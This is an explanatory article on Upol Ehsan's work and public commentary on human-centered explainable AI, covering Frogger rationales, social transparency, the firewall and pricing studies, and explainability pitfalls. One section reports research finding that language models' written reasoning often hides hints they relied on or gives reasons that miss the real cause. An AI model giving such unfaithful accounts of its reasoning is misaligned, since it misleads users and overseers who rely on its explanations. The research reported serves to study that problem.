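# Upol Ehsan's public talks, interviews and media commentary on explainable AI

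## Explainable AI and the record of Ehsan's public appearances

Upol Ehsan is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who works on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods to help people understand why an AI system produced a given output. He helped found human-centered explainable AI (HCXAI), his term for work on explanations that starts with who receives them and in what setting. Since 2019 he has also argued his case outside academic papers, in podcasts, invited talks, a magazine essay, press interviews and features by his universities. In these appearances he mainly argues that explanations of a model often fail the people who use it, that users also need to see what colleagues did with the system and where it is weak, and that an algorithm's harms can outlast the algorithm.

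### What explainable AI is

Radiologists use AI to read chest X-rays, and loan officers use it to judge applicants. In 2021, Ehsan told Andrey Kurenkov, host of the podcast of The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI research, that when a system helps make such serious decisions, "I need to be able to ask why." He considers any technique, strategy or philosophy explainable AI if it helps someone with a stake in the system, such as an end user, developer or data scientist, answer that question. The answer may be a sentence in plain English, a chart, or a data structure from inside the model that shows which parts of the model mattered.

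Ehsan traces explainable AI to the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from rules supplied by human experts. Those programs could list the rules they had applied, but a deep neural network cannot, because it learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, none of which is a rule that a person could read. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) told general readers that engineers had improved these networks largely by tinkering, so practical results ran ahead of theory. People can understand the mathematics of each step without being able to say why the whole network decided as it did. A model whose inner workings its users cannot read directly is therefore called a black box. Around 2016 or 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to fund work on the problem, and Ehsan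 dates the field's "second life" from about then.

Ehsan divides the field into three branches. Work on transparency tries to make the whole model visible, which he calls "clear boxing". Work on interpretability looks for models whose structure lets a trained person probe them and follow what they do. His example is the decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of questions. A tree for loans might ask whether the applicant earns enough and then whether they have missed a payment, and an analyst can trace the path to a refusal. Ehsan adds that a layperson could not do this. Deep networks cannot be read this way, so researchers turned to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method added to the model explains a decision after it is made.

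Many other researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Ehsan makes explainability the umbrella term, but he told Kurenkov that this "doesn't mean I'm right". His first two branches are hard to separate in practice, since a small decision tree seems to fit both. MIT Technology Review used a single term, "glassbox", for models simple enough that people can track how each piece of data affects them. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research told the magazine that she largely agreed with colleagues who want only glassbox models in high-stakes settings. Such models can match neural networks on structured data, such as tables of statistics. According to the magazine, deep networks have no substitute for images and text, so post hoc methods are useful there.

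A post hoc explanation can sound right without describing what the model computed. Joyce Chai, then at Michigan State University, made this point in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, about Ehsan's early system, which produced plain-English reasons for moves in the arcade game Frogger. Chai said the rationales justify the chosen action in terms people understand and do not attempt to explain the underlying decision process. Critics of the first paper had already raised the same objection with Ehsan. He later described his answer on a podcast, Humans of AI's *The Intersection of AI, Philosophy, and Humanity with Upol Ehsan*. He argued that people have no conscious access to their own neural firings either, yet two people who share a language can come to understand each other's minds. He saw no difference in principle if an AI agent took the place of one of them.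 The analogy supports using rationales to communicate, but it does not refute Chai's distinction, because people can also be mistaken about what caused their actions.

In the 2021 Gradient essay *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan calls it a myth that everything will be fine if engineers can just open the black box. He argues that some of what matters lies outside the box, among the people who work with it. An engineer and a passenger may need different explanations of the same self-driving car, so he would first settle the question "explainable to whom?"

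### His training and posts

Ehsan grew up in Dhaka, Bangladesh. He earned degrees in philosophy and engineering at Washington and Lee University, a liberal arts college in Virginia. He chose engineering partly to reassure his father that he would find a job, but he says he uses philosophy every day. On Humans of AI, he said he learned from a philosophy of science course that "science is nothing but a bunch of people working together", and that the argument about neural firings came from a philosophy of mind course.

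After college, Ehsan worked in management consulting and ran a startup. Some of his clients were using AI, and he saw it fall short in practice despite good intentions. He began his doctorate at Georgia Tech in about 2015, first working on head-mounted displays to help autistic children read social signals. He moved to explainable AI when his adviser, Mark Riedl, offered him a project that nobody else had taken because nobody knew what it would look like.

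He has also been an affiliate of Data & Society, where he studied the effects of algorithms in the Global South. In August 2024 Georgia Tech announced, in *AI Researcher Named to Harvard's Berkman-Klein Center Fellowship Program*, that he would join Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society as a 2024–25 fellow. The center now lists him as a former fellow and a faculty associate. He is an assistant professor at Northeastern's Khoury College of Computer Sciences, and according to his profile there, *Upol Ehsan*, he also consults for Fortune 500 companies and serves law firms as an expert witness. The story he tells most fully in his public case, about a firewall tool that security analysts ignored, comes from a paid consulting job for a company he does not name.

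### The appearances by date

Press coverage began in 2019 with the Frogger system. Georgia Tech's news release presented the system's explanations as a way to "inspire trust". Vice's *Scientists created a Frogger playing AI that explains its decisions*, written for the general public, repeated this theme. Its reporter interviewed Riedl by telephone and took Ehsan's only quotation from a press release. An article by the journalist Joe Dysart in Communications of the ACM had appeared by August of that year, when the blog post *More aims at explainable AI* (2019) excerpted it. Dysart quoted Ehsan at length on the system's design and sought comment from outside researchers, including Chai.

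The emphasis had changed by 29 January 2020, when MIT Technology Review published its article. The article opens with Ehsan as a passenger in an Uber self-driving car, but its main subject is over-trust, relying on a system or its explanation more than its reliability warrants. It quotes four researchers from other institutions as well as Ehsan and Riedl, and it discusses his work alongside other people's findings more fully than any other journalism in the record.

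Ehsan's essay in The Gradient followed in 2021. He wrote it in the first person as a less academic companion to a research paper, for readers who follow AI but do not necessarily read its journals. It introduces his second claim under the name social transparency, which means showing users, beside an AI recommendation, who did what with similar recommendations, when and why. He discussed the same ideas with Kurenkov in episode 18 of the magazine's podcast, an interview of about an hour and a half that is his longest statement in the record. They probably recorded it on 10 November 2021, since Ehsan said he would give a keynote "tomorrow on November 11th". Near the end he mentioned a new project on what happens to people after an institution stops using an algorithm.

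The third claim came from that project. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Student network talk* (2022) announced an online discussion with Ehsan for the Oxford institute's student network on 13 October 2022, titled "The Algorithmic Imprint". Ehsan uses the phrase to describe the effects of an algorithm that persist after it is withdrawn. On 2 May 2023 his university, Georgia Tech, published *The Algorithm and the Damage Done*, a feature based on an interview with him about his main case, the algorithm that graded British school-leaving exams in 2020.

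The Humans of AI interview is undated, but two remarks suggest it took place around 20 November 2023. The host, Sheikh Shuvo, refers to the weekend's events at OpenAI, which fits the board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive that month. Ehsan says that a conference accepted his paper on "seams" a few weeks earlier and that he hopes to present it in 2024. He uses "seam" to mean a gap between what users expect of an AI system and what it does in practice. Seamful design shows users selected seams so that they can act on them, whereas seamless design hides seams. The podcast introduces people who build technology to a wide audience, and Ehsan explains the idea with household examples, such as a map of where the Wi-Fi fails at home.

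All the claims appear together in the abstract of *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a one-hour talk at the University of Maryland's computer science department on 25 April 2024. Ehsan (2024) proposed to cover social transparency, seamful systems and the "afterlife" of algorithms. He also made the first claim more strongly than in the essay, writing that many popular XAI methods are "ineffective and even harmful in real-world settings". The abstract is good evidence of his position at the time, but not of how he defended it during the talk.

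Under the date 30 January 2025, the Berkman Klein Center listed an interview with Ehsan on Channel 24, a television station in Bangladesh. The interview covered his background, the difficulty of defining AI and the terms on which countries of the Global South should use it. The center quotes him as saying that to unlock AI's potential "we have to mitigate its misuse first".

Khoury College then published a three-part feature on its new professor. The part on explainable AI, Posner's *Inside the project to make AI explainable for all*, is undated but comes from 2025, since Posner places the fifth edition of Ehsan's annual workshop "this year in Japan". Another part covers the algorithmic imprint, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Khoury professor earns Harvard Berkman Klein fellowship to research harms* (2025) drew attention to it in July. The third covers his efforts toward a national AI strategy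 for Bangladesh. For 2026, his Khoury profile lists academic work, including a workshop on explanations for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and another on how AI-generated explanations can mislead.

### How far the record can be trusted

The essay is the safest source for Ehsan's wording, because he wrote it. The podcast transcripts need more care. The Gradient's seems to have been produced by speech-recognition software, with "XXXII" for XAI and "DC exams" for the GCE exams, the British school-leaving qualification. Some errors change the sense. At one point Ehsan appears to tell Kurenkov that explainability of AI "is not real", but his next sentence, about research in the 1980s, shows that he must have said "not new". In the firewall story he appears to call the system "technically not right" just after explaining that its advice was, on paper, not wrong. His precise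 figures for how many analysts used that tool before and after he changed it appear only in the podcast. In the essay he describes "almost zero to no traction" before and engagement that "shot through the roof" after. Use of the tool rises in both accounts, but both are Ehsan's own descriptions of the same confidential job, so neither independently confirms the other.

Shuvo's podcast also has slips. The paper on seamful explainable AI appears as "A Simple, Explainable AI", and Ehsan says that a solar eclipse gave the first proof that light has mass. Light has no mass, and the 1919 eclipse observations supported Einstein's prediction that gravity bends it. Such remarks are asides, but they are a reason to check his spoken claims against the papers.

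Features from Georgia Tech and Khoury College are dependable for Ehsan's posts and probably for his quotations, but much less so for claims that he was first or influential, because both institutions have an interest in his reputation. Posner writes that rationale generation, the technique behind the Frogger system, "allows large language models like ChatGPT to reason aloud". The technique used a small translation network, trained on players' commentary, to produce plain-language reasons, and Posner offers no evidence that ChatGPT's ability derives from it. Posner also gets the title of Ehsan's 2020 paper on HCXAI slightly wrong. Both universities report that NIST, the US standards agency, incorporated his work into its framework for managing AI risk. Posner ties this to the method for finding seams, while Georgia Tech reports it alongside the research on the algorithmic imprint, and neither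 cites a passage of the framework.

The biographies are not independent of one another either. The introductions to both podcasts, Posner's feature, and Ehsan's Khoury and Harvard pages all include the line that people who are not at the table should not end up on the menu, which suggests a common text. Later versions give him more credit. In 2021 Kurenkov introduced him as having coined the term human-centered explainable AI, Shuvo said that his work had created the field, and the Berkman Klein Center now says that his work "invented" it. His engineering degree also varies, from electrical engineering in both podcasts to physics-engineering in the Khoury profile.

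There is little independent journalism on Ehsan's work. The articles in Vice, Communications of the ACM and MIT Technology Review all appeared by January 2020, before he published on social transparency, seams or the algorithmic imprint. His biographies also mention coverage by CNN and VentureBeat, but give no titles or dates that would let a reader check it. The later interviewers were mostly sympathetic. Kurenkov had studied at Georgia Tech and hosted the podcast of the magazine that published Ehsan's essay, although he did ask about the obstacles to social transparency and how colleagues had received it. Ehsan listed risks including lost privacy, information overload and groupthink, and recalled that a developer had objected, "this is not explainability".

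## Why he says explanations fail the people who receive them

Ehsan first claims that who opens the black box matters as much as opening it. He said this on The Gradient's podcast in 2021, and in the abstract of his 2024 Maryland talk he gave it as the reason many popular methods fail in real settings. In its strongest form, the claim is that even an accurate explanation is useless if the person receiving it can neither act on it nor contest it. He told Posner that explanations built from a model's internal features are, for most lay users, "not actionable or contestable".

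### Riders, engineers and patients

Ehsan's example of a failed explanation is the Uber ride that opens MIT Technology Review's article. Uber encouraged anxious passengers to watch a "pacifier" screen, which showed the road from the car's point of view, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. He took the message to be "Don't get freaked out", but the alien-looking scene only made the ride feel stranger. An engineer might have used the display to find a fault, but a passenger could do little except look at it.

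Ehsan and Riedl drew the same contrast between rider and engineer in the 2020 paper that introduced HCXAI. Ehsan also told MIT Technology Review that an AI that diagnoses cancer should explain itself very differently to the oncologist than to the patient. Both contrasts are illustrations, and he did not report testing either. The idea was in circulation before he named it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, argued that a text or diagram is an explanation only if it has explanatory value for particular people. It also warned that a justification may persuade people without giving them knowledge, a concern that bears on Ehsan's own technique.

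The best evidence in the press coverage that explanations fail comes from a study by Vaughan's team at Microsoft, reported in MIT Technology Review. The team gave 11 of the company's AI professionals two popular tools that use charts to show what a model relies on. The model had learned from 1994 US census income data, and the tasks imitated data scientists' routine work. The tools sometimes helped people spot missing values, but more often people misread the charts, and some could not say what the charts showed. The tools also made them more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt that something was wrong or the researchers had altered the output so that it made no sense. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

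This supports Ehsan's view that opening the box is not enough, but it complicates a simple version of his argument. He and others complain that engineers design explanations for people like themselves, yet these explanations misled people who were like the designers.

### How the Frogger system produced its reasons

Ehsan's early answer was rationale generation, which produces a plain-language reason for an AI agent's action as if a person had taken it. For *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues had 12 people talk aloud about their moves while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. The players matched their remarks to particular moves, producing 225 action-reason pairs. The team used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate similar sentences for other situations in the game.

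The team then trained a neural network of the kind used for translation between languages. Its encoder turned each move, along with the state of the game before and after it, into a list of numbers, and its decoder turned that list into an English sentence. On three game maps, 69 to 80 percent of the sentences matched the grammar rule for that situation, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common rule. The network had therefore learned what a player would probably say at that point in the game, but its sentences did not necessarily give the agent's reason for moving.

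*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the generated sentences with real speech. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the explanation, and players could correct the text. Sixty players supplied more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. The team built two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog, the same information the game-playing agent used. The "complete-view" version received the whole board. When the frog moved right, the focused version's explanation referred to the cars to its left and in front of it. The complete version's explanation was that being "more centered" gave it more time to react to cars from either side.

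Participants generally preferred the more detailed "complete view" rationales, but Ehsan and Riedl acknowledged that these could use information the agent was not considering. They could therefore explain the agent's decision less accurately than the less detailed rationales.

Ehsan and his colleagues acknowledged in the 2017 paper that their "rationalizations" need not reflect the true decision process, and in the 2019 paper they described giving up an accurate view of the agent's decision for speed. They also dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it suggests making excuses, and recommended adding other methods where users need a deeper technical explanation.

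### The reply from Fodor

Ehsan answered critics of these rationales by arguing that people cannot observe their own neurons either. He drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom he had read as an undergraduate. In Ehsan's summary, Fodor held that people think in an inner language, "Mentalese", and translate it into a shared language when they speak. On Humans of AI, Ehsan said this answer to critics was one of the main reasons the paper was accepted.

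In Fodor's picture, a speaker translates a thought that the speaker actually had. The Frogger agent chose its moves by comparing Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each available action. The translation network received the board, the frog's position, the latest move and the number of lives left, but not the Q-values. It had learned its sentences from other players, so it would have given the same reason if an agent had made the same move at random.

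Still, people do manage with explanations that leave out the mechanism, as even Sarkar (2024), a severe critic of machine explanations, accepts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a paper for Ehsan's workshop series, Sarkar argued that when a language model explains an earlier answer, it runs again and predicts more text, with no record of the computation that produced the answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is meant to describe. As an example, Sarkar cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and were confidently told that they were. But human explanations rarely describe neurons and still serve everyday needs, Sarkar notes, and a model's text can help users reflect if the system labels it honestly.

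To understand each other, people need reasons that predict what someone would do in other conditions. If a colleague says she took the train because it was raining, listeners expect her to choose differently on a dry day. Researchers can likewise check whether a machine's stated reasons predict what it does when conditions change.

### What tests of language models found

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. This supports Ehsan's reply better than Frogger did, because the model uses its written reasoning as input when it answers, so the reasoning can shape the answer. Sarkar's argument is too sweeping if it rules this out. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer.

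In the most common test, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites 2025 results in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 openly available models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The two sets of figures come from different models and tests, so they do not show that faithfulness improved over the year.

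The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. A model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and attributed this to the show's fame. The researchers classed that explanation as missing the cause.

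Some of the evidence is more favorable to Ehsan. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though "far from perfect". *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and others that a model may keep writing long after it has reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work suggesting that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning rather than on the model alone.

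Ehsan asks what the difference is if an agent takes a person's place. That question now has an empirical answer, which varies from case to case. The Frogger network had no access to the values behind the agent's choice. A language model's reasoning only sometimes drives its answer, and a reader cannot tell when it does from the text alone.

The same contrast undermines Posner's claim that rationale generation lies behind ChatGPT's reasoning aloud. The Frogger technique used a second network to describe another program's move after it was made, whereas a language model writes its own reasoning as it works toward an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* credits that method to other researchers' work from 2021. Ehsan's paper was early in having an agent give humanlike reasons for a sequence of moves, which resembles what ChatGPT does on the surface, but nothing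 in these papers supports the claim that one led to the other.

### Who trusts which explanation

Ehsan's most direct test of "who opens the box" first circulated in 2021. In its published form, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 US undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos of three robots, some successful and some not. All three robots made identical moves and differed only in what they expressed:

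- The first gave reasons in plain English, produced by a version of the Frogger technique.
- Another only announced its moves, as in "I will move right".
- The last displayed its Q-values, without labels or any sign of which number belonged to which move.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, friendliness, intelligence, their confidence in each one, and their willingness to give it a second chance. They also explained each ranking in writing.

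The robot that gave reasons did best overall. Its odds of being ranked higher were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves. The AI students preferred it on all five measures, but the online workers clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness. The common summary that both groups liked plain-language reasons best omits this difference.

The AI students found the number robot harder to understand than the announcing robot, yet ranked it as more intelligent. They took the numbers as a sign of an algorithm at work and expected to use them later to find faults. One wrote that math had "an aura of intelligence". A few correctly guessed that the robot chose the move with the highest value, but even if the numbers had been labelled as Q-values, the students could not have learned from them why one move was better than another. The online workers preferred the announcing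 robot on every measure except intelligence, where they showed no preference. Some of them trusted the numbers for the opposite reason to the students. They could not follow the robot's output, so they "deemed it to be intelligent".

Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The finding is persuasive because the robots made identical moves, so none had earned a higher rank for competence than another. But the same reasoning applies to the winner, the robot that gave reasons in plain language. Participants also had more confidence in it, although it was no more capable than the others. They described it as a friend, rooted for it and enjoyed lines such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!" If a higher rating for the numbers was over-trust, much of this enthusiasm was too. Ehsan and colleagues treat it mainly as a preference for designers to build on.

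The study also measured impressions rather than reliance, because participants never had to decide whether to rely on a robot. The groups differed in more than AI training, as the paper acknowledges, since one consisted of students and the other of online workers. VentureBeat's 2021 headline, *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds*, overstated the result because the "experts" were undergraduates, typically in their third year.

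### Harm that nobody intended

The number robot became the model case for explainability pitfalls. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) defines these as "unanticipated and unintended negative downstream effects from AI explanations". The effects include misplaced trust, a wrong estimate of what the system can do, and decisions that go against the user's own interests. A dark pattern, by contrast, is designed to trick users. The researchers had shown the Q-values in good faith and did not expect unlabelled numbers to raise anyone's opinion of the robot. A company that knew of the effect could turn the pitfall into a dark pattern by displaying invented numbers.

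They think good intentions do not excuse the designer. They want researchers to test explanations on varied users, organizations to train both designers and users, and designers to make people stop and think, for example by asking what the system would have done in a different situation. They also mention seamful design as a source of useful friction. They did not test these remedies, and they admit that nobody can yet predict which explanations will cause harm. For now, people can use the concept to name a harm after they find it, which helps an auditor more than a designer choosing between two screens.

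The idea is hard to reconcile with a January 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. After describing how experts over-trusted charts, the magazine presented Ehsan and Riedl's plain-language reasons as a possible solution and ended by predicting that explanations anyone can understand "should help pop that bubble". Ehsan was more careful in the article, saying that the aim was also "to provoke reflection", not just to make users agree. Riedl recalled a match played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where he found the human commentary essential for following the game even though the commentary did not describe how the program worked. Such commentary helps a spectator, but a fluent account that is not about the machine's decision could increase over-trust in someone who must decide whether to accept the machine's advice.

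A later experiment on fact-checking suggests that plain language has a modest effect on judgment. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people assessed claims with help from an AI system. Some received a plain-language explanation of its verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some neither. The researchers had expected the uncertainty explanations to help people judge when to disagree with the system, but the two kinds of explanation did not differ in the expected ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same results, adds that participants said they used the explanations only somewhat less often when the AI was wrong (48.1 percent of the time) than when it was right (55.5 percent).

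### The case for models that people can inspect

If added explanations mislead both experts and lay people, one alternative is to use models simple enough to read without them. Advocates of inspectable models would do this wherever the stakes are high. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, gives the example of a small decision tree for loans. It approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, or more than 3,000 with no debt, and rejects everyone else. An applicant with 3,500 euros a month and a debt can see why they were rejected and that clearing the debt would get them approved. The explanation is true because it is the decision rule itself, and the applicant can act on it and contest it, so it is hard to improve on by Ehsan's own standard.

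Robbins, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that post hoc explanations have no ethical value. If people can verify an output, they do not need the explanation. When an algorithm calls a mole cancerous, for example, a biopsy can show whether it is right. If they cannot verify the output, as when an algorithm picks the "best" candidate for a job, they need to judge the considerations behind the choice. But they cannot check whether the explanation reports those considerations correctly, just as someone who knows no German cannot judge a translation from it. Robbins compares post hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He does think explanations can have a scientific use. If one pointed to an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, researchers could test it.

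The argument is strong for hiring and lending, but it has gaps. A biopsy checks the moles that the algorithm flags, but if the algorithm wrongly calls a mole harmless, there may be no biopsy, and an explanation might make a doctor look again. Robbins also overstates how hard it is to check an explanation. Researchers can change the feature it names and see whether the output changes, which is the principle behind *Would this change your answer?*. Such tests can expose a false reason, though they cannot reveal everything a model does.

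Consistent with Ehsan's argument, a 2018 study by Vaughan, described in MIT Technology Review, found that transparency could make it harder for non-experts to detect and correct a model's mistakes because it gave them too much information. A real lending model would have many more branches than Robbins's example. Inspectability ensures that a true explanation exists, but someone still has to put it in a form the applicant can use. For images and free text, the magazine saw no simple substitute for deep networks, so following Robbins's advice to avoid black boxes wherever interpretability is required would often mean not using AI at all.

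The two sides could settle much of this with an experiment that measures decisions instead of preferences. Loan officers and applicants would work with an inspectable model, a black box without explanations, or a black box with either technical or plain-language explanations. The researchers would plant errors in the advice and false reasons in some of the explanations. If Ehsan is right, explanations suited to each group would help its members reject bad advice without also rejecting good advice, and the same explanation would help one group more than the other. If Robbins is right, people would accept false reasons about as readily as true ones, and only the inspectable model would give them real control. The Microsoft professionals' trust in nonsensical charts supports Robbins's view, though there were only 11 of them and nobody had designed the charts around their needs in the way Ehsan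 recommends.

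## What he says users need besides the model's reasons

Users can learn more about a model from better explanations or by inspecting the model itself. Ehsan's second claim is that they also need to know what their colleagues did with the model's advice and where the system tends to go wrong. He usually introduces this claim with a story from his consulting work.

### The firewall tool that analysts ignored

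A firewall controls which of a network's ports, the numbered channels through which computers exchange data, are open to traffic. Staff open ports and forget to close them, and each forgotten port gives an attacker a possible way in. A large company has too many ports to check by hand, so the company in Ehsan's story had an AI system that suggested which ones to close. On The Gradient's podcast, he said that the system was about 90 percent accurate and its explanations were good, yet less than 2 percent of the staff used it. The company assumed that the algorithm or its explanations needed work. In Ehsan's essay for The Gradient, the team's director guesses that they need better models and better plain-language rationales, and supposes that this is why they hired Ehsan.

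In the podcast version, the system advised a young analyst, whom Ehsan calls Julie, to close a few ports that nobody had used for a long time. She knew little of the company's history and agreed. The ports belonged to a backup data center, which sits idle until something fails and then needs its ports open. Two weeks later the company suffered a breach and a heavy loss, and it fired Julie. Ehsan does not explain how the closed ports contributed, but presumably the company could not reach its backups.

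Ehsan's remedy was social transparency, which here meant showing a record of colleagues' decisions beside the advice. Julie might then have seen that a veteran analyst, "Bob", had ignored the same advice three months earlier because these were backup ports. Ehsan said that use of the tool rose from 2 to 96 percent after the company added this record.

The essay does not mention Julie and gives a different explanation. After interviewing, surveying and observing the staff, Ehsan concluded that they ignored the tool because they alone faced the consequences of its mistakes. Nobody would fire the AI for being wrong, and the analysts had no legitimate way to contest its advice. In the podcast, the problem is that they lack the knowledge to tell good advice from bad. Both explanations could be true, but a record of past decisions helps more with the lack of knowledge. It would let Julie point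 to Bob if things went wrong, but the AI would still face no consequences.

The jump to 96 percent does not show that the analysts made better decisions. Julie was one of the few who did use the tool, and she lost her job as a result. If the system is right about 90 percent of ports, it is wrong about 100 in every 1,000, and what matters is how many of those errors the staff now catch. Ehsan did not give that number or say what counted as use. He also said the company could now retrain its models on the recorded decisions. If it did so before anyone measured the 96 percent, a better model may explain part of the rise.

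Other researchers have also found that a model's reasons can fail to help users. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes an effort to add explanations to a tool that classifies source code for cybersecurity analysts. The researchers tried popular methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a result. Promoters market these methods to non-technical users, but people with little AI expertise could not make sense of the output. The researchers concluded that analysts need simpler, higher-level explanations that interrupt their work as little as possible. Adding colleagues' comments would instead give analysts more to read.

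### The pricing scenario

The research paper behind this claim, *Expanding Explainability* (2021), uses an invented case. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies and asked them what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. The answers converged on who did what, when and why, which the participants named the "4W". The team then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, most of them in sales, cybersecurity or healthcare. The paper does not describe the firewall project, and the 2 and 96 percent figures are not in it or in Ehsan's later paper on seams.

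Each of the 29 participants played a salesperson who had to quote a price for access-management software to a client called Scout. The AI recommended $100 per account per month and listed some of the factors behind the price, including the salesperson's quota, what similar customers paid and what the product cost to provide. Participants named the price they would offer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed that only one in ten colleagues had sold at the recommended price, and showed them the records of three past decisions. In one, a sales director named Jess had rejected the AI's price, writing that she could not lose a profitable long-term customer during the pandemic. She offered 10 percent below cost and made the sale.

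After reading the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average offer fell by a third, from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. The offers also moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Ehsan and colleagues interpret the change as greater caution based on a fuller picture, but it is equally consistent with people copying a director. One participant took Jess's discount as a sign that selling below cost was acceptable and that "I might be able to do" the same. Since the scenario had no correct price, nobody can say whether $73.80 was a better offer than $110.70. The researchers could have begun to separate learning from deference by showing some participants a director who had misjudged the client.

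The interviews support one part of Ehsan's case. He told Kurenkov that designers should help users calibrate their trust, not just increase it, even if users then reject the advice. Several participants said the records made them trust the AI less and themselves more. Ehsan wants that effect when the AI is wrong, but the study could not test whether people would still accept good advice.

On Humans of AI, Ehsan made a stronger claim for this work, calling it the first to show that one could increase a system's explainability "without touching a line of code in the model". He argued that if people know no more about the algorithm than before, but understand the system better once they see the social record, then explainability must have a social component. The reasoning is sound, but the study did not test anyone's understanding. It collected prices, confidence ratings, rankings of the four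 questions and participants' comments, in which some participants said that they understood the situation better. The paper describes its insights as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning that they should guide further design but do not establish that the design works.

Posner nevertheless credits the paper with showing that this makes AI systems more understandable. Ehsan and Riedl's later *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) is more precise about what the record explains, referring to the explainability of a "human-AI assemblage", the people and the model working together, rather than the model alone.

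### Whether this counts as explainability

Ehsan also used that distinction to answer the developer who objected that this was not explainability. He replied that an AI system at work consists of people and a model, so information about the people helps explain the system. He added that the tool's increased use at the firewall company helped win over doubters. But people may use a tool more for many reasons, so the increase doesn't settle what "explainability" means.

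Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the salesperson in the Scout scenario needs to know both why the model recommended $100 and why they should offer that price. The developer is right about the first question, since the listed factors address it if they are accurate, and Jess's comment adds nothing. But Ehsan is right about the second, where Jess's comment may matter more than anything the model can supply. The paper suggests displaying the two kinds of information separately, because participants wanted to know where they were placing their trust.

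Ehsan gives two reasons for not simply adding the missing facts to the model's data. The first is that a dataset is a snapshot of the past, while working practices change. The second is that security firms do not want some facts in a dataset that hackers could steal. The first reason fits the pandemic discount well but Julie's case less well, because a fixed list of protected backup ports would have been more reliable than a comment she might have overlooked. The worry about theft also applies to Bob's comment, since an intruder could read it as easily as a dataset.

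### Where he would use it, and what it costs

Ehsan thinks social transparency adds little when the stakes are low, as with song recommendations, or when people work alone. His main high-stakes example is radiation oncology, where by late 2021 he had been working with doctors for more than two years. Patients and treatment centers differ, so there is often no single correct plan, and specialists develop their standards together. For example, an AI might recommend a dose of radiation to the left optic nerve, where a mistake could destroy the patient's sight. The AI may have no record that the patient is already blind in one eye, which changes what the treatment puts at risk.

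The example shows how a model can miss a decisive fact, but a doctor would expect to find that fact in the patient's records. Colleagues' decisions would help more in showing how others have treated similar patients. One participant in the 2021 study compared this to a tumor board, where specialists meet to discuss difficult cases.

Somebody has to write the comments, however, and one participant who worked with oncologists said that getting such busy doctors to give a system feedback was "a really hard sell". Ehsan accepts that the extra work needs an incentive. He says the firewall analysts were willing to write comments because these were useful to them from the first day, whereas people who label data for a future model may never benefit.

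The record also exposes the people in it to surveillance and prejudice. A security analyst told Ehsan and colleagues that the record would help with audits after an attack, but warned that some organizations "love to surveil people". Names and profile pictures can trigger prejudice about race or gender, and Ehsan added that staff in a multinational may look down on colleagues in certain locations. He also said groupthink could arise if employees who are not allowed to contradict their boss see the boss's comment beside the AI's advice. A participant from human resources thought this would be especially harmful in hiring.

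Leaving out names would reduce some of these problems. Participants ranked what colleagues did and why they did it almost equally, with mean ranks of 1.90 and 1.97, far ahead of who they were (3.03) and when they acted (3.10). Several suggested showing only a general profile, such as a person's position. That would protect privacy but might not prevent deference, because it was Jess's position as a director that gave her discount so much weight. Old records can also mislead users after the model is updated, because a colleague may have rejected an earlier version's advice. The paper recommends warning users when this has happened.

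### Seams, dead zones and loans

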